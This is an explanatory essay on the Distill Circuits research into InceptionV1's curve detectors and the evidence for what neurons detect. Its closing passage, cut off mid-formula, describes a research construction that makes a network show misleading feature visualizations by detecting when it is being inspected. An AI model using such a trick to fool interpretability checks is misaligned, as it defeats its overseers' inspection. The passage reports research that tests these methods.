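# Converging lines of evidence in the Distill Circuits work on InceptionV1

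## InceptionV1 and the Distill Circuits thread

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles about what happens inside a neural network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and seven co-authors, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published it between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Their field, interpretability, is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Olah's group examined single neurons and the connections between them, mostly in one network, InceptionV1, while most researchers in the field were looking for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. The group concluded that many of these neurons detect things a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head, and based such conclusions on several methods instead of one score.

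### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1 in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it in that year's ImageNet contest as GoogLeNet. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. GoogLeNet won with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that for about one image in fifteen, the correct label was not among its five best guesses. That score came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network with one crop per image had a top-5 error of 10.07%, and the Circuits thread analyzes a single network of this kind.

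InceptionV1 is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with weights (adjustable numbers). Training runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts each weight to make the correct label more probable. The label is the only target, and nobody marked curves, wheels or ears in the images, so any detector for them arose because it helped classify the photographs.

The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer turns it into a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 channels, meaning 64 numbers at each position. Each channel holds the output of one detector, which uses the same weights at every position (this weight sharing makes the layer convolutional). The Circuits thread calls a whole channel a neuron, or a unit, so unit 379 of the layer mixed3b, written 3b:379, is one detector with an output for each position.

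To compute neuron j at position (x, y), the network takes a small window of the previous layer's grid, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, and adds the products to a constant bⱼ:

hⱼ(x, y) = bⱼ + Σ W(Δx, Δy, i, j) · aᵢ(x + Δx, y + Δy)

The sum runs over all neurons i of the previous layer and all offsets (Δx, Δy) inside the window, and its result hⱼ is the pre-activation. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative values with zero, so that aⱼ = max(0, hⱼ), and the neuron "fires" wherever aⱼ is positive.

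The weights W between two layers form a four-dimensional array, which nobody can look at directly. But Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that fixing one earlier neuron and one later neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid, 5×5 for a 5×5 filter, that a researcher can plot as a small image. When the earlier neuron fires at a given offset, it pushes the later neuron up if the weight there is positive and holds it down if the weight is negative.

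Because the windows are small, a neuron's value depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. The filter sizes and step lengths in the published design give a neuron at the end of the 5×5 path in mixed3b a receptive field of 91 by 91 pixels, about two fifths of the image's width.

From the fourth convolution on, InceptionV1 consists of Inception modules. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step (which keeps the largest value in each window) in parallel, and stacks their outputs as channels of one layer. Large filters over many channels take a lot of computation, so a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of channels, creating a bottleneck. In mixed3b, the 5×5 path reduces 256 input channels to 32 before producing 96 output channels. The Circuits articles usually multiply the weights on both sides of the bottleneck together and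 treat the product as one set of weights. This leaves out a ReLU, and the articles acknowledge that it can mislead where the ReLU matters.

The early layers, with the names that the Circuits authors use, have these sizes in the published design:

| Layer | Filters | Grid | Neurons | Typical detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | edges at a set angle (Gabor filters), colour contrasts |
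| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | edges, with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | module | 28×28 | 256 | early curves, small circles, triangles |
| mixed3b | module | 28×28 | 480 | cleaner curves, spirals, object boundaries |
| mixed4a | module | 14×14 | 512 | complex shapes, first three-dimensional forms |

Further modules, mixed4b to mixed5b, follow before the final classification. The first five layers, called "early vision" in the thread, contain 1,056 neurons. Distill puts the total for the whole network at around 10,000. The outputs of the layers and modules add up to only about 5,800 channels, so the larger figure presumably also counts internal parts such as the bottlenecks. With either count, a small group could hope to go through every neuron by hand, which was the plan. In the slides for a talk, *An Introduction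 to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah put the number of neurons the group understood "quite well" at about 3,000, with roughly 80% coverage in early vision.

### The thread

The work began in 2018, when Olah first tried to explain neurons by reading their weights. Gabriel Goh extended this and found the first pattern that recurred across neurons. Cammarata then traced larger and deeper circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote talk at a 2019 workshop. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), appeared on 10 March 2020 and set out the programme for the rest of the thread.

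A survey of early vision and a first article on the curve detectors followed the same year. In December, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described families of neurons in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. The neurons in a family sit in one layer and respond to rotated, recoloured or mirrored versions of the same thing. The other five pieces came out within eleven weeks in early 2021. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond where fine texture meets smooth texture. Three days later, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, and built an artificial copy by hand. *Visualizing Weights* followed in February. The thread ended in April with two studies of larger structure. *Branch Specialization* (2021) examines how neurons are grouped within the parallel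 paths of a layer, and *Weight Banding* (2021) examines a striped pattern in the weights of the last layer.

Distill asked readers to treat all of this as "early stage exploratory research". A thread was a new format, meant to be less finished than a full journal article, and its organisers acknowledged that it might turn out to be a terrible idea. Anyone could propose a contribution in an open chat channel. Authors already in the thread decided what went in, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. By the time of his talk, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, about 20 of them active.

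The plan also included critical commentary by experts from neighbouring fields, printed between the articles, but none appears among the nine published pieces. In July 2021 Distill stopped operating as a journal, citing burnout among its volunteer editors. Existing threads could continue, but this one did not grow further. In the same announcement, which Olah and Cammarata helped to draft, the journal responded to a complaint that it published too many articles by its own editors. It said that editors at arm's length made the decisions and that the articles were good for readers. Without the planned commentary, readers have to judge the articles by the evidence in them and by what others found later.

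### Three claims and an old dispute

Olah and Cammarata's essay makes three claims, modelled on the three Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong view was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong, and they labelled their claims speculative.

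*Zoom In* claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that they can be studied rigorously. A feature is a property of the input to which some part of the network responds. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another. The simplest case is a single neuron, which the paper studies most. But some neurons respond to several unrelated features. Unit 4e:55, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and describes them as a major challenge to the circuits programme.

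The claim about circuits is that weights connect features into small subgraphs that can also be studied rigorously and understood. In mixed4c, a middle layer of the network, a neuron that detects cars has weights that favour windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Once researchers know which earlier neurons detect windows and wheels, they can read those weights as a crude description of a car. The claim about circuits therefore depends on the claim about features. Olah illustrated this with a computer program in which every variable has a name but its value is a row of question marks. Weights are similarly meaningless until one knows what the neurons they connect represent.

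Universality is the claim that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers only anecdotal evidence for it and says that circuits research could survive if it proved false. If universality holds, a careful catalogue of InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier, is a start on a "periodic table of visual features" for all classifiers. If it mostly fails, researchers must begin again with each new model, and would do best to pick the few that matter to society.

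Researchers had already proposed versions of the claims about features and universality, and they disagreed about whether neurons were meaningful. Textbook accounts of deep learning describe layers that build up from edges to parts to objects, and many researchers treated the existence of meaningful neurons as almost trivial. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had reported in 2014 that object detectors emerge in networks trained to recognise scenes, and Alec Radford and colleagues had found a neuron in a language model that tracks the sentiment of a review. Work on the other side included that of Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and of Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, who found that a model using only small local patches does surprisingly well on the same task. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples,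 images altered slightly to fool a classifier, to patterns too faint for people to notice. Other sceptics argued that interpretable neurons matter less to a network than uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread the ones they found.

Olah and colleagues noted that many of these papers are more careful than their reputation suggests. Part of the trouble was vocabulary, since people had no settled way to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that happens to go with the object. Olah's example is unit 4b:409, which fires for pictures of dog heads. It might detect dog heads, snouts over a wide area, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads, and photographs that excite it will look much the same in all three cases. Olah and colleagues reported that thousands of hours with individual neurons had persuaded them that the typical neuron is understandable, but their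 experience gave a sceptic no particular reason to agree.

### How to judge a claim about a neuron

The two sides also had no agreed way to settle the matter. Olah and colleagues borrowed a description from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, calling interpretability a field without a paradigm, in which researchers had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. They saw two common proposals for evaluation. Deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, a fixed test that scores how effective an interpretability method is, while human-computer interaction researchers leaned towards user studies, which test methods on their intended users.

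Both proposals tend to measure whether a method is useful. But a useful method can still leave its users with false beliefs about a given neuron, and a score for the method does not show whether 4b:409 detects heads or fur. "Zoom In" instead proposes studying the network as a biologist studies an organism, by making an empirical claim about this particular network and then looking for observations that would prove it false.

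Claims about a circuit of a few neurons are much easier to test in this way than claims about a whole network, because few simple statements hold for all of a network's behaviour. If a researcher understands a circuit, they should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights. Olah reported that in one such edit, the group removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. However, a true statement about a few neurons covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about whole models down into statements about circuits, but they did not demonstrate this.

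Machine learning had little tradition of testing claims like these, so the authors turned to neuroscience, where researchers have long argued about what a given cell responds to. The authors credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on the importance of studying neurons as families and on their failure to use tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies.

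### Why curves

The group's main test case was a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to similar curves at different orientations. They fire for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and somewhat more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

Olah and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because of where they fall in a dispute over what neurons detect. Nearly everyone accepts that the first layers of vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that later neurons detect ears, cars or faces. A curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. A sceptic would have to either accept that meaningful features exist past the first layer or say which part of the evidence for curve detectors failed.

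Curve detectors were also practical to study. A short program can draw a curve at any angle, radius and colour, so the experimenter controls exactly what the neuron receives. Dog heads are harder to generate; the authors suggested rendering them from a three-dimensional model, but conceded that such methods become laborious for abstract features. Mixed3b is also only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can trace the weights all the way back to the image.

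Curves are also a feature one would expect. Neuroscientists had already found cells in animals that respond to them, and it is easy to guess how a network might build them from edges and what it might use them for. This makes the claim easier to believe, but also a weaker test of whether the methods can establish something nobody had in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* provides a stronger test, because few people would have thought of that feature in advance. Neither case covers ears and faces, the features over which opinion was most divided. But the methods are more general. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, and none depends on the feature being a curve.

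## What it means to say that a neuron detects curves

The claim that a neuron detects curves combines several claims, and a sceptic can accept some and reject others. The weakest is that when the neuron fires strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve. Olah's group thought this fairly easy to show, but a neuron that detects clocks would also pass this test, because clocks have round rims. In its first article on the curve detectors, the group therefore set out four further claims, which it called causality, generality, purity and family.

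### Four claims

*Causality* is the claim that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves in photographs. To refute it, a researcher would have to find something that accompanies curves, perhaps the numerals on a dial or the shading on a ball, and show that it makes the neuron fire in images without curves, while a curve alone does not.

*Generality* is the claim that the neuron responds to curves of many radii, and that colour, brightness and texture make little difference. A neuron that fired only for dark curves on a light background would refute it. The claim doesn't specify how many radii are enough, and there must be some limit, since a curve of very large radius is almost a straight line. The curve detectors respond partly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The group treats these edges as curves of infinite radius, which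 supports generality, but a sceptic could count the response against purity. A fair test therefore needs a range of radii chosen in advance.

*Purity* is the claim that the neuron has no meaningful second function. A class of images without curves that regularly fired the neuron would refute the claim, but no number of images consistent with it can prove it. The group did not count weak responses to edges and angles as a second function, because they are a natural by-product of the way the network detects curves. The weights limit this exception, which could otherwise excuse any response. A neuron that adds up evidence from short pieces along an arc must respond a little to a straight line that matches a few of the pieces, but it need not respond to fur.

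Curve detectors may also have the function of detecting fur. They fire slightly more when small lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect the group calls combing. The group suggested that combing might let the network use curve detectors to detect fur in some contexts, but it also suggested several other explanations and didn't favour any of them.

Calling the neurons a *family* means that together they cover curves of all orientations. An orientation to which none of them responds would refute this. When the group plotted the responses of the ten neurons in mixed3b around a circle, the plot had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which counts against the claim taken literally. Part of the explanation was that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. Including them in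 the family improves its coverage, but it is doubtful that they are pure curve detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found that one of them, 3b:359, breaks down mainly into two separate curve features and a remaining double one, and that other learned features fill the gaps.

### Two senses of cause

"Causality" in this list covers only half of what people often mean by the word. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, distinguish two lines of research. Some researchers change the input and measure the neuron, for example by removing a word from a phrase and recording how much the neuron's activation changes. Others change the neuron and measure the output, for example by suppressing or doubling the activation of a neuron in a language model and recording how well the model still fills in a missing fact.

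The claim that a neuron detects curves means that curves in the image cause it to fire. Feature visualization tests this directly by changing pixels and keeping the changes that raise the neuron's activation. But the procedure uses only the layers up to the neuron, so the optimised images would be the same even if no later layer used the neuron's output.

Whether the neuron affects the network's output is a separate question, which researchers usually test by ablation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) defines a neuron's causal effect by comparing the network with and without the neuron. It averages the changes in accuracy and loss (the error score that training reduces), each as a fraction of the network's total. A positive result means the neuron improves the network's predictions.

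A neuron can detect something without having much effect on the network's performance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an experiment on language-model neurons that fire for French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The survey grades claims about features by the evidence they need, and a claim that the network uses a feature requires intervening on that feature.

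Neuroscientists tend to define representation partly by how it is used. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) lists four things that experiments can show about a neural response, using the brain's response to faces as an example. The response is sensitive if it carries information about faces, and specific if little other than the face changes it. It is invariant if it stays the same when position and lighting change, and functional if it makes the information available to other processes, such as those that control movement. Invariance is close to the group's generality, and specificity covers much of causality and purity. None of the group's four claims corresponds to "functional". *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) is stricter, and argues that claims about representations must ultimately be claims about the causal structure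 of information processing in the brain.

Someone could establish all four of the group's claims and still not know whether these neurons' responses to curves affect how InceptionV1 classifies photographs. It is still reasonable to use "detect" in a narrower sense that doesn't require such an effect, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke even when the building is empty.

### The seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the curve detectors, and the last three are based on the weights. They said they found feature visualization the most convincing evidence for causality, drawn curves for generality, and dataset images sorted by activation for purity. The other entries in this table follow from what each method varies and what it holds fixed.

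| Argument | What the researchers did or found | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimising an image to fire the neuron reliably produces a curve | Causality; purity, in so far as repeated runs give only curves |
| Dataset examples | ImageNet images that fire the neuron strongly show curves at the expected angle; moderate ones show poorer or tilted curves | Purity; generality across natural images |
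| Synthetic examples | The neuron responds as expected to drawn curves that vary in orientation, curvature and background | Generality; causality, since the drawing contains little besides the curve |
| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one curve detector gradually stops firing and the next begins | Family |
| Feature implementation | The weights into the neuron amount to a readable method for detecting curves | Causality; purity, apart from many small weights that nobody has explained |
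| Feature use | Later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature | Purity, if all the later uses involve curves |
| Handwritten circuits | A copy with weights set by hand responds much as the original does | Causality, since the proposed method turns out to be sufficient; family |

None of the seven arguments uses ablation. Feature use comes closest, because it follows the weights forward to the neurons that receive the curve detectors' output. This gives a reason to expect that removing the curve detectors would matter, but it doesn't measure how much. The group had the technique, and listed editing circuits to ablate neurons among the methods that came out of its work on curves. It probably left ablation out because the seven arguments were meant to answer what makes these neurons fire.

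Purity appears in four rows but is still the hardest claim to establish. For example, Cammarata and colleagues compared their handmade copy with the original on drawn curves, which would not reveal whether the original also fired for something unrelated to curves. Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case". They took three things as established: curves cause the neurons to fire, each neuron responds to curves at its own angle, and any other stimuli that fire them are rare or have a weaker effect.

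This claim is weaker than "no meaningful secondary function", and it depends on the collection of images. A stimulus that is rare in ImageNet might be common in X-rays or satellite pictures. A rare response could also be important, since a neuron could strongly affect the network's answer on the few images where its second function came into play. Only an experiment on the output could show whether it does.

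### Clocks, cups and cats

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are pictures of clocks, and these images fit the description "clock detector" about as well as "curve detector". But a clock detector should not respond to an arc drawn on a plain background, and 3b:379 responds strongly to one. The clocks therefore excite it because of their curved rims.

Clocks may still have helped form the neuron. The group also guessed that combing occurs because many curves in the modern world have lines at right angles to them, like the marks on a dial or the spokes of a wheel. If so, photographs of clocks helped train a neuron that does not detect clocks, so knowing why a neuron formed is not enough to tell what it responds to.

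Unit 4a:406, in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, is harder to classify. It appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Dataset images show that this is because it fires for the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers decided that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and they offered it as an example of how interpretability "can be subjective". They had to make a judgement call because people usually think of an abstract shape and a coffee cup as different kinds of thing, and the network passes from one to the other in mixed4a.

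The group's concession concerns the description of 4a:406, not its activations, which nobody doubts. The neuron is impure if described as a curve detector, because of the two extra angles, but pure if described as a rim detector. Purity therefore depends on the description, and a researcher who finds a neuron impure may not have thought of the right one yet. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by the high-low frequency detectors, which later seemed simple to them.

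Experiments can sometimes settle which description of a neuron is right. A detector of tilted circles, for example, should respond more to a whole circle than to any one of its arcs, which can be tested by comparing its responses to both. But when two descriptions predict the same responses to every image tried, the choice between them comes down to a preference for the simpler or more familiar one. For the neurons in mixed3b, Olah and colleagues narrowed the choice by excluding from the term "curve detector" neurons that use curves to detect a larger shape, such as a circle, spiral or hourglass, as well as neurons for lines and sharp corners.

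No better description seems to be available for 4e:55. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimised several images for this neuron at once, with a term that pushed the images to differ, and obtained cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues rejected explanations based on a hidden common pattern, such as one shared by eyes and headlights, because the optimised images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle feature in common. Cat faces do cause 4e:55 to fire, so the statement "4e:55 detects cat faces" can meet the criteria of causality and perhaps generality, but still mislead anyone who takes the neuron's firing as a sign of a cat.

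### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things, as 4e:55 does. Another InceptionV1 neuron combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, so it fires for both. They call this kind of neuron multifaceted. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction. Researchers still have to decide what counts as unrelated, much as the group had to decide about cups and curves.

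Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot examine one at a time.

Olah and colleagues attributed some of these neurons to what they called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons. Their evidence was the car detector in mixed4c. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, they concluded that the mixing saves neurons and is not a failure to tell the two apart.

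The saving works because cars and dogs seldom appear together. Shi and Li's survey gives a small example that shows the arithmetic. Let f₁ be 1 if a car is present and 0 otherwise, let f₂ do the same for a dog, and store both in one number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer can recover the car as max(0, h) and the dog as max(0, −h), except when both are present, because h is then 0 and the layer misses both. If each appears independently in 1% of images, both appear in one image in 10,000. A network that used h only for cars would miss the dog in one image in 100.

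Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs like the car and the dog above, and at 90% it stored all five.

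If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues explain why with two neurons that each carry one feature. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees spreads each feature equally over both neurons, which makes both polysemantic. There are still only two features, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. The responses of 4e:55 therefore show that it is polysemantic, but not why. The car circuit is better evidence for superposition, because the researchers could trace a clean feature into the neurons that mix it with others.

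## Evidence from the images that excite a neuron

To find out what a neuron detects, a researcher can look at images that make it fire, either by searching a dataset for them or by making one through optimisation. Olah's group used both methods on the curve detectors because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A photograph that excites 3b:379 may contain a curve, a clock face and a kitchen wall, and optimisation helps to show which of these matters. An optimised image may look unlike any photograph, so researchers also need photographs to see what the neuron does in ordinary use.

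### Making an image that excites a neuron

Feature visualization leaves the network's trained weights alone and changes the image. The researcher first chooses an objective, which is the number to make as large as possible. It can be a neuron's value at one position, its values over the whole grid, or the score of a class in the last layer. If h is the objective and x the image, the researcher looks for

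x* = argmax h(x)

which is the image for which h is largest. The search starts from random noise. At each step the computer works out, for every colour value of every pixel, how much h would rise if that value rose slightly. It then shifts each value a little in the direction that raises h:

x ← x + η · ∂h/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for each image in *Feature Visualization*.

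This plain version works poorly because it produces an image full of fine noise, to which the neuron responds very strongly. The three researchers thought this noise was closely related to adversarial examples. They traced part of it to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same kind of noise in images optimised for combinations of neurons, and adopts the remedy from 2017.

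The remedy is regularisation, which adds restrictions that push the image towards the structure of natural pictures. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, but this also suppresses genuine edges. Another randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small amounts before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third uses a separate model trained on natural images. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it uncertain which details come from the network under study and which from the separate model.

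*Feature Visualization* relied mainly on randomly shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5% and rotating it by up to 5 degrees. It also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels. This changes which direction is steepest, and therefore which of many possible images the search reaches. The paper could not establish whether this only sped up the search or further restricted the result.

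A single run yields one extreme image, while a neuron may respond to several things. To bring these out, the researchers optimised several images at once with a diversity term, the device that produced cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55. For each image they built a table G, called a Gram matrix. Each entry multiplies the responses of two channels at every position and adds up the products, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is

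C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where the cosine is 1 if the tables of images a and b are proportional and smaller if they differ.

For unit 4a:143, a single optimised image had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so the researchers concluded that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, the diversity term can also add things unrelated to the neuron, and the researchers gave eyes as an example of this too.

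### Why the group saw a causal link

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* argues that feature visualization "establishes a causal link". The image starts as noise, and the optimiser changes pixels only to make the neuron fire more strongly. A photograph that shows a clock's rim will usually show its numerals too, whether or not the neuron responds to them, but the optimiser adds numerals only if they raise the activation.

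For the curve detectors in mixed3b, every run of feature visualization produced curves, even with the diversity term added. The group took this as strong evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different things. The images also showed details a researcher might not have thought to test, such as colour contrast and combing.

The argument shows that a curve is enough to make the neuron fire. But it proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally well to the noise that optimisation produces without regularisation. Every pixel of that noise is also there because it raised the activation. Researchers get a curve instead of noise because they regularise, which they do to learn how the network handles natural images. That is a good reason, but it means the optimised image reflects their choices as well as what activates the neuron.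 The statement about "any pixel" is also too strong if regularisation changed some of the pixels.

Another limit is that the optimiser only looks for the maximum, so it often produces superstimuli, images that excite a unit far more than any photograph does. In a recent case, described in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers optimised an image to raise a model's prediction of activity in a brain area that responds to faces. The image raised the prediction about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The researchers warned that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

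Olah's group saw the same difficulty. A neuron might respond very differently at lower activations. For example, it might fire equally weakly for untidy curves and for something unrelated, and a search for the maximum would miss this. The diversity term gives some protection, but the search still favors high activation. The group concluded that there was no substitute for looking at how the neuron responds to dataset images.

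### 3b:379 on ordinary photographs

The group did this in detail for one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, because some of the work had to be done by hand. On crops of ImageNet photographs, the neuron's average pre-activation is about −200, well below the threshold, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Above zero, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises, so strong responses are very rare.

The usual practice is to look at the top few images. The group instead drew random samples at every level of activation and laid them out side by side:

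| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | What the images show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves: too flat, at the wrong angle, or with some other defect |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle |

The images change gradually from good curves to poor ones, as one would expect from a curve detector. In the bottom row, a curve facing the wrong way lowers the neuron's activation more than an image with no curve. A clock detector would have no obvious reason to behave like this.

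Each crop gives only one number, however, so the group used attribution to find which part of the crop was responsible. Because the pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, it splits exactly into contributions from earlier neurons. If a neuron in mixed3a has an activation of 2 at some position and its weight to 3b:379 is 30, it contributes 60. A weight of −30 would give −60. The group then optimised an image to excite the earlier neurons in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions, so that the image would show what had inhibited 3b:379 as well as what had excited it.

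For the photographs that fired 3b:379, these pictures showed curves. The group took this as evidence that 3b:379 is not a clock detector.

The method's split into contributions is exact only for the layer directly before. The 5×5 path to 3b:379 passes through a bottleneck whose ReLU the calculation leaves out, so the contributions from mixed3a are presumably approximate. The attribution pictures also rely on feature visualization, so if optimised images give a false idea of what the neurons in mixed3a detect, the pictures could be misleading too.

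### The 800 labelled images

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one excited 3b:379, so that the neuron's activations could not influence his judgement. The images came in equal numbers from bands of activation 100 units wide. He used four labels. A "curve" had an orientation similar to that in the optimised image and crossed most of the picture. An "imperfect curve" had at least one significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees from the optimised image's orientation, and an "unrelated" image had no curve.

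The activations of 3b:379 separated the four labels cleanly, with high activations for curves and low ones for the other labels. But the neuron also fired for many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The group looked at the attribution pictures for these images and found that many contained subtle curves he had missed. After labelling hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The group suggested that in such cases the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector".

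The clean separation across the bands doesn't show how common each band is. Each band had the same number of images, so the rare strong activations were heavily over-represented. To correct for this, the group weighted the share of each label within a band by how often that band occurs in ImageNet. The strong activations then nearly disappeared from the plot, which mostly showed the neuron silent or barely firing.

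The group argued that frequency is the wrong weight, since a neuron that barely fires has little effect on the next layer. It weighted each activation by its size as well as its probability, which gives that activation's contribution to the neuron's expected value (its average activation). The following invented numbers, for 1,000 images, show how much difference this makes:

| Activation | Images | Labelled as curves | Activation × images | Part due to curves |
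|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 890 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

The total activation is 10,000, so the average is 10. Curves account for half of the total, although they make up only 19 of the 110 images for which the neuron fires. The ten strongest images contribute as much as the hundred weak ones.

Curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the real neuron's expected value. The group called this a conservative measure, because strong activations may matter even more than their size suggests. Max pooling, for instance, passes on only the largest value in a window. The group attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but 55% is much lower than the top images would suggest. Taken at face value, it means nearly half of the neuron's output comes from images in which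 a person looking for curves did not find a suitable one.

The group also admitted a more serious weakness, which is that most of the images labelled as curves make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. In the invented example, 40 of the 49 curves do. If "detecting" means firing at 500, 90% of the images the neuron detects are curves (its precision), but it detects only 9 of the 49 curves, or 18% (its recall). Researchers normally plot precision against recall to judge a detector, but the group left out this plot because it thought labelling errors would dominate the recall.

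If the labeller wrongly saw a curve in 3% of the 890 silent images, he would produce about 27 false curves, nearly all of the 30 in the table. When one kind of image is very common, even a small error rate on it can produce more false cases than there are true ones. The sampling magnifies these errors, because each label from a common band represents a large part of the dataset.

But the group did not measure the labelling error rate. They could have estimated it by having a second person label the same images or by having Cammarata label some of them twice. Labelling error therefore remains a plausible but untested explanation. On this explanation, both kinds of disagreement were Cammarata's mistakes. He missed a curve when the neuron fired and he saw none, and he was at least partly mistaken when he saw a curve and the neuron did not fire. The group supported the first claim with attribution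 pictures but reported no similar check of the second.

The only labeller was an author who expected to find a curve detector, but this matters less because he could not see the activations. His expectations could have made him apply the label "curve" too freely, but he could not have favoured the images that excited the neuron most. The clean separation between labels is therefore good evidence that an image contains a curve when the neuron fires strongly. It is much weaker evidence that the neuron fires strongly whenever an image contains a curve. That is easier to test with drawn curves, because nobody has to label them.

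### Networks built to fool the method

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made the most thorough attack on feature visualization. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show anything at all. In InceptionV1 they took a last-layer unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualization. The task is easy, because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Three more units complete the circuit:

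B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

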